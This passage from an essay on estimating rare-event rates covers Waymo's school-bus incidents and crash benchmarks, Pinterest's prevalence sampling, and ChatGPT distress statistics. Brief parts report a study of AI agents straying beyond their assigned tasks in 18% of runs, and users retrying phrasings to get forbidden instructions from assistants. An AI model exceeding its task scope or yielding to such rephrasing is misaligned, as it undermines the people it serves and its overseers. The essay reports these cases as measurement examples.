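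A self-driving company should expect the same pattern. If it audits 1,000 of 2 million unflagged miles and finds one event, that event has a weight of 2,000 and adds 1,000 IPMM to the estimated rate. The right response would be to find out why the detector missed it and search the logs for similar events.

### Capture-recapture

A company can avoid searching at random if someone else has recorded some of the events. Ecologists count animals in a similar way. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

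Suppose an independent source, such as roadside cameras, records 10 true events during the 2 million miles, and the company's detector flagged 8 of them. Its estimated recall is 80%. If $A$ is the number of true events the detector flagged, $B$ the number in the independent source and $C$ the number in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{A \times B}{C} = \frac{30 \times 10}{8} = 37.5$$

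The company should count an event as caught if the detector flagged it, whether or not anyone has reviewed it yet. Otherwise it would mistake partial review for poor detection.

Ten events are too few to estimate the recall precisely. Its 90% interval is 49% to 96%, which gives a range of 31 to 61 for the total number of events, even if we treat the count of 30 as exact.

The method also assumes that the detector is just as likely to flag the events in the independent source as any others. In practice, both will probably favour conspicuous events. Suppose there are 40 true events, half of them conspicuous and half subtle:

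| Type | True events | Flagged by the detector | In the independent source | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Subtle | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 10 | 9 |

The detector's true recall is 75%, but the comparison estimates it at 90% and the total at 33 events. The best independent source therefore records events for reasons unrelated to how easily the car's own software can detect them. It also has to cover the same driving and use the same definition of an event.

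### The school-bus cameras

Cameras on school buses come close to being such a source. Buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that photograph vehicles passing while the bus's stop arm is out, and in 2025 the school district found Waymo cars in its footage. The public documents don't establish that Waymo had missed any of the events the cameras caught.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025, citing a single media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta on September 22. That case prompted the Austin school district to check its own bus camera footage. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found 20 passings in the footage since classes began in August, none of which its bus drivers had reported. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025),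 an NHTSA official's email to Waymo on November 24, mentions a letter from the district that cited 19.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release that it deployed widely in mid-September. It dated the first known event to September 22 and said that its own field monitoring had found it, without a police citation. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but the report doesn't say whether they were the same event. By October, Waymo's engineers were analysing "increased rates" of cars passing stopped school buses, so the company too was already tracking how often this happened.

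Comparing the totals doesn't settle the question either. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the district's 19 or 20 incidents, but citations are penalties, not Waymo's own count of incidents. The district also counted every illegal passing since August, while the recall report covers only one fault, and a passing in August could have had another cause.

Settling this requires matching the incidents one by one. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how it had first learned of each incident and what process it had used to identify those it found itself. NHTSA also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would provide the exposure needed to calculate a rate. None of these documents contains Waymo's answers.

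If Waymo's records showed that it had flagged 18 of the 20 Austin incidents before the district contacted it, its estimated recall would be 90%, with a 90% interval of about 72% to 98%. Only incidents flagged before that contact should count, because Waymo could have added others after hearing about them from the district. The estimate would apply only to Waymo cars passing school buses in Austin, and would be little help in judging how well Waymo detects traffic jams.

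An outside record is useful because it can capture events that a company's own detector misses. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. If a company's detector relied on such answers, the mistake that caused the event would also keep it out of the count, but the bus's cameras would still record it.

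## From an estimated rate to a safety claim

The company has to decide whether a rate of 15 IPMM, with a 90% interval of 6.5 to 29.6, is good enough to put the software on public roads. At that point the rate is still a prediction. Once the cars carry passengers, the company also builds up a crash record, which it can compare with that of human drivers.

Before release, a company can use reviewed logs to estimate the rate of any behaviour it defines, including behaviour that injures nobody. Crash records cover only reportable crashes and come too late to help decide whether to release the version that produced them. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2023) therefore use crash records to confirm earlier predictions. They add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself show that a system is free of unreasonable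 risk.

### How Waymo uses predicted rates

Industry standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo's safety case is a structured set of claims and evidence that its process for testing and approving software meets this definition. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before each release, and three of them rely directly on event rates.

| Criterion | What Waymo predicts | What it compares the prediction with |
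|---|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | An adjusted human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowings | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or successes per encounter | Targets for the rules it prioritises |

The traffic jams in the running example would count as impeded progress. Waymo considers the planned size of the deployment when it sets these targets, which makes sense because a jam rate that residents would hardly notice with 50 cars could be a serious nuisance with 5,000.

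Waymo hasn't published the targets. Favarò and colleagues leave them out, arguing that the industry and regulators should first agree on which metrics to use. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* mentions a "stringent quality bar" but gives no number. These papers also don't specify whether the estimate or the upper limit of its interval has to meet the target for a release. The collision criterion refers only to confidence in the calculated difference from the human benchmark.

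Missing one target doesn't necessarily block a release, because Waymo weighs the twelve criteria together and none formally outranks the others. However, a single event has blocked a deployment in the past. The person responsible for each method recommends a target, a steering committee of senior leaders reviews it, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation so that managers can't loosen them after seeing the results, but outsiders can't verify this.

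### A ceiling of 20 IPMM

Suppose the company's ceiling for traffic jams is 20 IPMM. The estimate of 15 is below the ceiling, but the upper limit of 29.6 is above it, so the data don't show that the software is good enough to release. They don't show that it is too bad to release either, because the lower limit of 6.5 is below the ceiling.

Each confirmed event adds 2.5 IPMM to the estimate. The software passes with up to 7 confirmed events if the company requires only the estimate to be below 20, but with at most 3 if it requires the upper limit to be below 20. The table shows how often software with a given true rate would pass under each rule, assuming the Poisson model and the running example's amount of review.

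| True rate (IPMM) | Approved if the estimate is below 20 | Approved if the upper limit is below 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 43% |
| 15 | 74% | 15% |
| 20 | 45% | 4% |
| 25 | 22% | 1% |
| 30 | 9% | 0.2% |

A test that compares the estimated rate with the permitted rate passes software with a true rate of 25 IPMM more than a fifth of the time. Using the upper limit instead of the estimate almost never passes such software, but it also rejects most software whose true rate is half the permitted rate.

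With more evidence, the stricter rule rejects less software that meets the ceiling. Completing the review here wouldn't quite be enough to pass, since the upper limit would be 20.3 if the estimate stayed at 15. For an 80% chance of passing, software with a true rate of 15 would need about 4.5 million fully reviewed miles, while software with a true rate of 10 would need about 1 million. A company struggling to prove that its software meets a ceiling may therefore do better to improve the software than to collect more miles.

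### Who should bear the uncertainty

If the company judges by the estimate, an unlucky sample can expose other road users to software that shouldn't have passed. Using the upper limit instead shifts the risk of an unlucky sample to the company, which may face extra review and delay. It seems better for the company to bear that risk, because it decides how many candidates to review and profits from the release, whereas other road users can't narrow the interval.

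The best counterargument is that delay can also do harm. Waymo's Safety Impact Data Hub, a public web page of crash statistics, cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In that modelling, deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

This argument is strongest when the new software would replace something worse. If the version already on the road causes 25 jams per million miles, rejecting a version with an estimate of 15 keeps the worse one in service. The company should then ask how likely the new version is to be better, which is a separate question from whether it meets the ceiling. The argument is much weaker for a first launch in a city that has no robotaxi jams.

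Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo can limit a release by capping the fleet's mileage, releasing a version in stages and allowing more miles in some cities than in others. If the first stage were 100,000 miles, even a rate of 29.6 IPMM would mean only about 3 jams. That may be acceptable for the sake of learning more about traffic jams, but the same number of collisions with pedestrians would be hard to justify. The first stage would also provide little reassurance, because even 100,000 miles without a jam would give an upper bound of 30 IPMM.

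### What the miles stand for

A rate applies only to driving similar to the driving it was estimated from. When deciding whether to release a new version, Waymo combines tests of that version with data from earlier versions that it still considers relevant. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that this mix affects how much confidence the prediction deserves.

Combining data from different versions can hide a high incident rate in the new one. Suppose 1.5 million of the 2 million miles came from an old version with 10 IPMM, and 0.5 million came from a new version with 30 IPMM. The combined rate would be 15 IPMM, which meets the ceiling of 20, even though the rate for the version the company wants to release is well above it. The confidence interval doesn't account for this because it assumes that all the miles share one rate.

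The choice of roads matters in the same way. A version approved for moderate rain will drive through more of it in some cities than in others, which is one reason Waymo sets mileage limits by city.

Waymo's public crash record also combines all versions of its driverless software. Recent versions account for much of the mileage because the fleet has grown so fast. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total through December 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so over a third of the 271.3 million miles through June 2026 were driven in the first half of 2026.

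### Crashes in simulation

For simulated miles, the company also has to know whether dangerous situations lead to crashes as often in its simulator as in reality. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this on three world models, which are AI models that generate possible continuations of a driving scene. When the scene was half a second from a real collision, two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced a collision in 9% and 12% of their continuations. A new model trained on accident videos did so in 86%.

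The new model also produced collisions in 8% of continuations of routine clips from a similar source, compared with 2% for the other two. On nuScenes, a separate collection of ordinary driving, no model exceeded 1%. Even 1% is far too high for estimating rates directly, because if each clip covered a tenth of a mile, it would mean 100,000 false collisions per million miles.

Human reviewers can reject false collisions, but they never see collisions that the simulator wrongly omits. A company that reviews its simulated events should therefore worry more about a simulator that produces too few collisions, like Vista or GEM, than about one that produces too many. The paper did not test Waymo's simulator.

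Driving after release tests the predictions. Waymo explained in its 2020 account of its safety methods that monitoring shows whether the cars meet the metrics used to approve them. If the company predicted 15 jams per million miles and the cars had 25 in their first million miles after release, it should doubt the prediction, because a true rate of 15 would produce 25 or more only about 1% of the time.

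### Choosing a human benchmark

Comparisons of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers can go wrong in several ways, such as by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That makes 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right kind of benchmark. Using the first would make Waymo's relative crash rate look almost twice as high.

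Location matters too, because robotaxis spend much of their time in busy areas. Waymo divides each city into small map cells and weights the human crash rate $b_c$ in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there:

$$B = \sum_c \frac{m_c}{m}\,b_c$$

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that does 60% of its driving in the centre, the human benchmark should be 4.4. A fleet with a rate of 3.5 would look worse than human drivers if compared with their 2.8 average, even though its rate is below the 4.4 benchmark.

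The effect in San Francisco was large. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that early testing took place in areas with crash rates below the county average. After the commercial launch, the benchmark for the areas where the cars drove was over 30% above that average.

Waymo can't make the same correction for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo's fleet drives about four times the average human driver's share of overnight miles. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the human benchmark is probably too low in this respect, which makes Waymo look worse than it should.

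Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. By a US government estimate, 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, and Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for them. In the study by Kusano and colleagues, this adjustment raised the benchmark from 1.92 to 2.80 IPMM (about 46%). Waymo does not adjust its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

### Waymo's crash record

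Waymo's hub covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It includes crashes regardless of fault. Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals only on charts, so the intervals below come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, to the crash counts implied by its published figures.

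| Outcome | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Waymo rate (IPMM) | Human benchmark (IPMM) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The intervals for the reductions treat the human rate as known. Waymo's own method allows for uncertainty in both rates. If Waymo has driven $m$ miles, human drivers have driven $M$ miles, and Waymo's crash rate is $R$ times theirs, then a crash from the combined data is one of Waymo's with probability

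$$p = \frac{Rm}{Rm + M}$$

Waymo calculates an exact binomial interval for $p$ and converts it into an interval for $R$. The human data cover billions of miles, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's own count, and the two approaches give almost the same answer.

Neither interval accounts for errors in the benchmark. Removing the under-reporting adjustment would lower the injury benchmark to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%, which is still large. The serious-injury figure is less robust because it depends on about 3 crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. One more serious crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

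The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where it had no such crashes. In Atlanta it has driven only 8.6 million miles, and at the human rate we would expect about 1.9 crashes over that distance. The chance of seeing none at that rate is 15%, so the Atlanta result is weak evidence. The same chance is about 3% for Austin and less than 0.01% for Los Angeles.

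The hub also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, so this comparison does not cover the closed-lane fault behind the November 2026 recall.

### An outside comparison

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger tried to avoid the under-reporting adjustment in *Rise of the machines* (US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026). They read descriptions of 736 self-driving vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted a "maybe" as a yes. Only 22% of the crashes qualified.

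Waymo had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, and the choice of benchmark may explain much of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used the crash rate for the whole urbanised area, 2.40 per million miles, whereas Kusano and colleagues used the rate for San Francisco county, which was 5.86 in 2022. Waymo's rate of 1.56 would be a 73% reduction against the county rate.

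Insurance claims are another check that doesn't depend on police reports. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers.

Given these comparisons, Waymo's cars have very likely had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Part of the reduction comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure. Empty cars can't explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

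### How many miles it takes to make a claim about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. It includes deaths in its figures for serious injuries.

A well-known RAND study calculated how many miles a company would need to drive without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, restate the calculation. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, with 95% confidence,

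$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

This figure seemed far out of reach when Waymo had driven a few million miles. Waymo has now driven almost as many miles as the figure requires, and it reported in an earlier update that it was adding over 4 million a week. But the calculation applies only if nobody has died, and its result depends heavily on the fatality rate of human drivers.

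Scanlon and colleagues put the US rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. City streets may need a different benchmark. Teoh and colleagues' data for human drivers on non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas include 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. The table shows the miles needed, in millions, if the fleet has had zero, one or two fatal events.

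| Human benchmark (per 100 million miles) | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (US deaths, 2013) | 275 | 435 | 578 |
| 1.20 (US deaths, 2024) | 250 | 395 | 525 |
| 2.2 (vehicles in fatal crashes, city streets) | 136 | 215 | 286 |

Waymo would meet the city-street standard with one fatal crash in 271.3 million miles but narrowly miss it with two, even if the other driver had caused both. To meet the 2024 national rate over the same distance, it would need to have had no fatal crashes.

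Measuring the death rate precisely would take far longer. To estimate a rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, with 95% confidence, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take about 8 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would drive that far in about 37 years.

Zhao and colleagues reduce the number of miles by taking earlier evidence, such as simulation results, into account. Suppose that before road testing the company has confidence $c$ that its cars have at most a hundredth of the human death rate $p$. Their method makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with this belief, which is that the true rate is otherwise just above $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, the company can be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers when

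$$\frac{c\,e^{-0.01pn}}{c\,e^{-0.01pn} + (1-c)\,e^{-pn}} = 0.95$$

This takes only 69 million miles if $c$ is 90%, but 476 million if $c$ is 10%, which is more than in the RAND calculation. The 69-million-mile figure assumes a very optimistic starting point. For comparison, Waymo's serious-injury rate is about a twentieth of the human rate.

Both calculations also assume that the software stays the same. A fatal crash may lead the company to redesign the software, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the earlier miles could then be out of date.

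### What companies have to report

Since 2021, an order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which a self-driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At first companies had to report almost any contact. Since June 16, 2025, the threshold for property damage has been closer to the one at which human drivers have to call the police.

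That change makes it hard to compare raw counts from before and after it. In its release notes for the hub, Waymo (2025) lists separate federal files for the old and new versions of the order. The change affects the main results less because companies still have to report every alleged injury and airbag deployment.

The federal order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone. As of December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of no company except Waymo that had published detailed mileage for its deployed fleet. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes and 64 driverless Waymo crashes that were serious enough to include, but without Cruise's mileage they couldn't tell which company had the higher rate. They recommend mandatory mileage reports by month, location and type of operation.

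California requires more from companies that test on its roads. Since 2014, they have had to report any collision that causes damage. Their annual disengagement reports also list each test vehicle's autonomous miles by month, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. The disengagement rate is a poor measure of safety, and Zhao and colleagues warn that treating it as one encourages companies to avoid disengagements rather than danger.

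European and United Nations rules focus more on the standard a system must meet before approval. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines EU Regulation 2022/1426 and UN Regulation 157. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties that baseline to the conditions in which the system will operate. A company could therefore choose an unsuitable benchmark more easily under the UN regulation, for example by comparing a car on quiet roads with human drivers on all roads.

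### Objections to rates from private logs

Crash reports at least follow a public definition. For traffic jams and other events short of a crash, the company writes the definition, keeps the logs, trains the reviewers and sets the target. A small change in the definition can matter more than the confidence interval. If the company decided to count a jam only when it delays someone by more than two minutes, and half of the 30 estimated jams caused shorter delays, the rate would fall from 15 to 7.5 IPMM with no change in the driving.

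Waymo's main reply is to assign the safety case and the release process to different people within the company. Favarò and colleagues say that certified safety experts who did not develop or carry out the release process lead the safety case, and that another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This should catch some mistakes, but all these people work for a company that wants to release its software.

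Regulators can also demand evidence. In an investigation opened in 2026, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each reportable crash, from 30 seconds before contact until the event was over. The video lets investigators check how Waymo described the crashes it reported, but it doesn't help them find true events that reviewers rejected or the detector missed.

An independent driving test would avoid relying on the logs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes certifying a vehicle at a stated level of confidence if it passes all of a set number of test cases. Such a test could reveal that a car can't handle a merge or a crossing pedestrian. It would be less useful for traffic jams, which can result from unusual combinations of circumstances that nobody thought to test.

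An outside audit of the review process seems more promising. Waymo has had a third party audit its remote assistance programme, which sets a precedent for letting outsiders examine sensitive operations. Under confidentiality, auditors could recheck a random sample of rejected candidates using the company's own definition of an event, then publish how many true events they found.

Companies could also disclose more without releasing any footage. In the running example, anyone could recalculate the estimate of 15 and its interval if they had the definition of a jam, the mileage and the seven counts from the three tiers. If the company had also published its ceiling of 20 beforehand, outsiders could see that the estimate was below the ceiling but the upper limit of the interval was above it.

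## The same estimates for online content and AI assistants' logs

Suppose the 2 million miles in the running example were 2 million conversations with an AI assistant, and the event were a reply that gives a user dangerous instructions. If software flagged 4,000 conversations and the three tiers of reviewers produced the same counts as before, the estimate would again be 30 events. That is 15 per million conversations, with a 90% interval of 6.5 to 29.6. The formulas require random sampling, correct verdicts and a measure of exposure, and each raises new problems when the logs record what people read and write.

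### Views, messages and users

The choice of exposure matters more here than in driving. If 500,000 people held those conversations, each conversation had ten messages, and each event involved one dangerous reply, the rate is 1.5 dangerous replies per million messages. The rate of affected users is 60 per million if every event involved a different person, but only 20 per million if ten people account for all 30 events.

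A rate is also less certain when the events come from the same few users or programs. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, gave 200 AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) the same 18 tasks in a virtual test environment. Agents strayed beyond their assignment, for example by opening something outside the task folder, in 641 of the 3,600 task runs (18%). Because only 72 of the agents (36%) ever did this, an interval for the 18% has to be at least two and a half times as wide as one that treats the tasks as independent.

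Content platforms often count views because a post that nobody opens harms no readers, and one popular post can do more damage than thousands of obscure ones.

### Pinterest's daily samples

The image-sharing platform Pinterest measures what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given policy. Dobi and colleagues call this share the prevalence. If item $j$ had $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 if it broke the policy and 0 if it didn't, the prevalence is

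$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Each day the system draws a random sample of items, with larger chances for items that have larger weights:

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

$s_j$ is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. In production both exponents are 1, so an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views times its risk score. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection, and an item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median. The scores affect which items the system samples, but not whether an item counts as a violation.

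Let $p_i$ be the chance that a single draw picks item $i$. The estimate from $m$ sampled items is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^m C_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^m C_i/p_i}$$

This applies the same inverse weighting as Waymo's estimator to both the violating views and all views. With both exponents at 1 and $\epsilon$ negligible, the views cancel out and each sampled item has a weight of $1/s_i$. Suppose the sample contains 100 items with a score of 0.5, of which 40 are violations, and 900 items with a score of 0.01, of which 1 is a violation. Then

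$$\hat\theta = \frac{40 \times 2 + 1 \times 100}{100 \times 2 + 900 \times 100} = \frac{180}{90{,}200} \approx 0.2\%$$

even though 4.1% of the sampled items broke the policy. More than half of the estimate comes from the one low-scoring violation, much as a single event dominated Waymo's case study.

Pinterest reports a 95% interval of $\hat\theta \pm 1.96$ standard errors. To get the standard error, it calculates $C_i(Y_i-\hat\theta)/p_i$ for each sampled item and finds the standard deviation $S$ of these values. If $A$ is the average of $C_i/p_i$, the standard error is about

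$$\frac{S}{A\sqrt{m}}$$

Pinterest also bootstraps each day's sample, because a few heavy items can upset the normal approximation.

Intervals of this kind are unreliable with 6 confirmed events, but Pinterest usually has far more. For three example policies, it labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day and can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. The paper's formulas imply that each daily estimate is about as precise as one based on 500 to 900 equally weighted violations. For rarer violations, Dobi and colleagues suggest larger samples, stratification or weekly totals.

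The system stores each sampled item's views by country, part of the site and age of the content, so analysts can calculate a separate prevalence for each segment from the same sample. Small segments will contain few violations, and their estimates will have wide intervals.

Weighting by risk as well as views raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples between 6 and 11 times. More violations don't guarantee a better estimate, though, as the paper's simulation shows. Raising the exponent on the score from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At 4, a fifth of the sample consisted of violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. (The square-root rule would give an exponent of 0.5 if the scores were true probabilities, but the simulated scores understated the differences in risk.)

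### A language model as the reviewer

Pinterest replaced most of its human reviewers for prevalence studies with a language model that takes the policy and the item as input and returns a verdict with a short reason. Labelling became about 15 times faster and over 10 times cheaper than with human reviewers alone, and Dobi and colleagues describe the quality as comparable. Pinterest now runs prevalence studies daily instead of monthly or quarterly. Ten times as many labels for the same money would make a confidence interval about three times narrower.

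The extra labels don't reduce the model's own errors, so Pinterest checks those separately. Policy experts label a reference set of items, and a new metric goes live only if the model's results are close enough to the majority verdict of three human reviewers. After launch, people recheck a random part of the daily sample, drawn with the same weights.

The choice of model can change the measured rate. Among single models tested on one policy, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest recall, 14 percentage points below that of one trained human reviewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, 4 points above. If the human reviewer caught 80% of violations, switching from Claude to Gemini would raise the number caught by 27%, even if the content stayed the same. Pinterest is trying to detect weekly changes of 5% or 6%, so it has to recheck its labels with every model update. Taking the majority verdict of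 three model runs brought the results closer to the human reviewer's.

Since false positives outweigh missed violations when violations are rare, Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect. Before accepting the change, it labels the same items again and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts. That is sensible for an alarm, but the company should check sudden falls as carefully, because the published series will tend to be too low if experts correct only the rises.

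Like Waymo, Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

### Human reviewers and users who adapt

YouTube's system, as Liu described it in 2019, relied on human reviewers, who are slower and cost more. Liu estimates that measuring prevalence to within 20% takes about 100 confirmed violations. If one video in 10,000 broke the rules, a uniform sample would need about a million reviews to find that many. YouTube therefore had to sample carefully, whereas Pinterest can also improve precision by collecting more labels.

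Slow verdicts could bias YouTube's estimates. Pinterest largely avoids this problem because it gets its labels within a day, but its estimates are vulnerable to changes in its labelling model. Liu assumes that reviewers are always right and leaves their errors for later work, while Dobi and colleagues treat errors as a central part of the measurement.

Facebook had to measure even rarer violations with human labels. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes policies violated by only one item in 10,000 to 100,000. Reviewers labelled roughly 1,000 items per policy each day, so on many days the sample contained no violations. For these policies, the company reported the upper limit of a 95% interval instead of the estimate.

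The simpler of the two methods groups items by score and adds one imaginary violation, split evenly across the groups. Suppose reviewers label 30,000 items over 30 days, sampling each group in proportion to its size, and find no violations. The upper limit is then about 3 in 30,000, or one in 10,000, almost exactly what the rule of three gives. The true prevalence could be a tenth of that limit or less.

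People who post banned content also have a reason to learn what the classifier misses. This is a bigger difference from driving than the unit of exposure, because other road users rarely try to fool the detector. Pinterest's estimator is partly protected because the risk score only affects sampling. When Dobi and colleagues simulated much less informative scores, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval grew 63% wider. The estimator isn't protected against content that fools the labelling model itself, which would count as harmless however often the system sampled it.

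Users of AI assistants can adapt within a single conversation. Someone who wants forbidden instructions may try 20 phrasings of a request and succeed with one. That counts as one failure in 20 if the unit is the reply, but one in one if it is the conversation. Users also share the phrasings that work, so an assistant's failure rate can rise without any change to the software.

### Rates from ChatGPT conversations

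In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The percentages below come from that publication. The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses after an update |
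|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | About 80% |

The shares of users and messages measure what users wrote, not how often ChatGPT failed. They are like a count of the stopped school buses a car encounters, rather than of those it passes illegally. For ChatGPT's failures in real use, OpenAI reports only the percentage by which they fell. A 65% fall could mean that the rate of undesired responses to these messages dropped from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

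The definitions also vary within a row. For suicide, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The ratio of the two figures therefore doesn't show how many such messages an affected user sends.

OpenAI's software flagged the conversations using detailed written definitions. The company says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It doesn't say whether people checked the flagged messages or a sample of the unflagged ones, and it gives no confidence intervals. With so many messages, sampling error may be tiny, so the detector's errors are the larger worry. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

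Rates per user are especially sensitive to false alarms, because each message a heavy user sends could trigger one. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a typical user sends 70 messages a week. If one flag is enough to count a user, the detector would wrongly flag about 0.07% of users each week. That would equal the entire estimated share of users with signs of psychosis or mania, although the false alarms would equal only a tenth of the estimated share of messages with such signs.

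Experts also disagree about what ChatGPT should have said. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from different models, and pairs of experts agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Two reviewers who each judged 85% of cases correctly, with independent errors, would agree at about the same rate. OpenAI used these responses to compare models on difficult conversations, so the failure rates for these responses don't apply to ordinary use.

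### Privacy limits on human review

Conversations with an AI assistant may contain private information, such as a user's medical history, whereas driving logs mostly show public roads. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the UK AI Security Institute and others, includes filtering out sensitive or personally identifiable information among the steps for preparing logs. This protects users but can remove context a reviewer needs to reach a verdict, such as an earlier message that shows whether a threat was a joke.

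A company can use a language model to review most conversations and show people only a few. Pinterest's labelling model receives the content but not the viewer's identity. But measuring recall requires people to check unflagged logs too, and these are the hardest to justify reading because nearly all of them are harmless private conversations.

If users can refuse to have their conversations reviewed, the conversations that remain may not be typical. Suppose a fifth of all conversations can't be reviewed and have three times the event rate of the rest. If a company measured 15 events per million in the conversations it can read, the true overall rate would be 21 per million. Weighting can't correct this, because the excluded conversations have no chance of review. The company should leave them out of the exposure as well and report the rate only for the conversations it could read.

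Dubois and colleagues also advise oversampling rare but important cases, such as mental health crises, when exploring logs. Estimating a rate from such a sample requires recording each case's probability of being sampled and weighting the results accordingly.

### Rates from AI agents' logs

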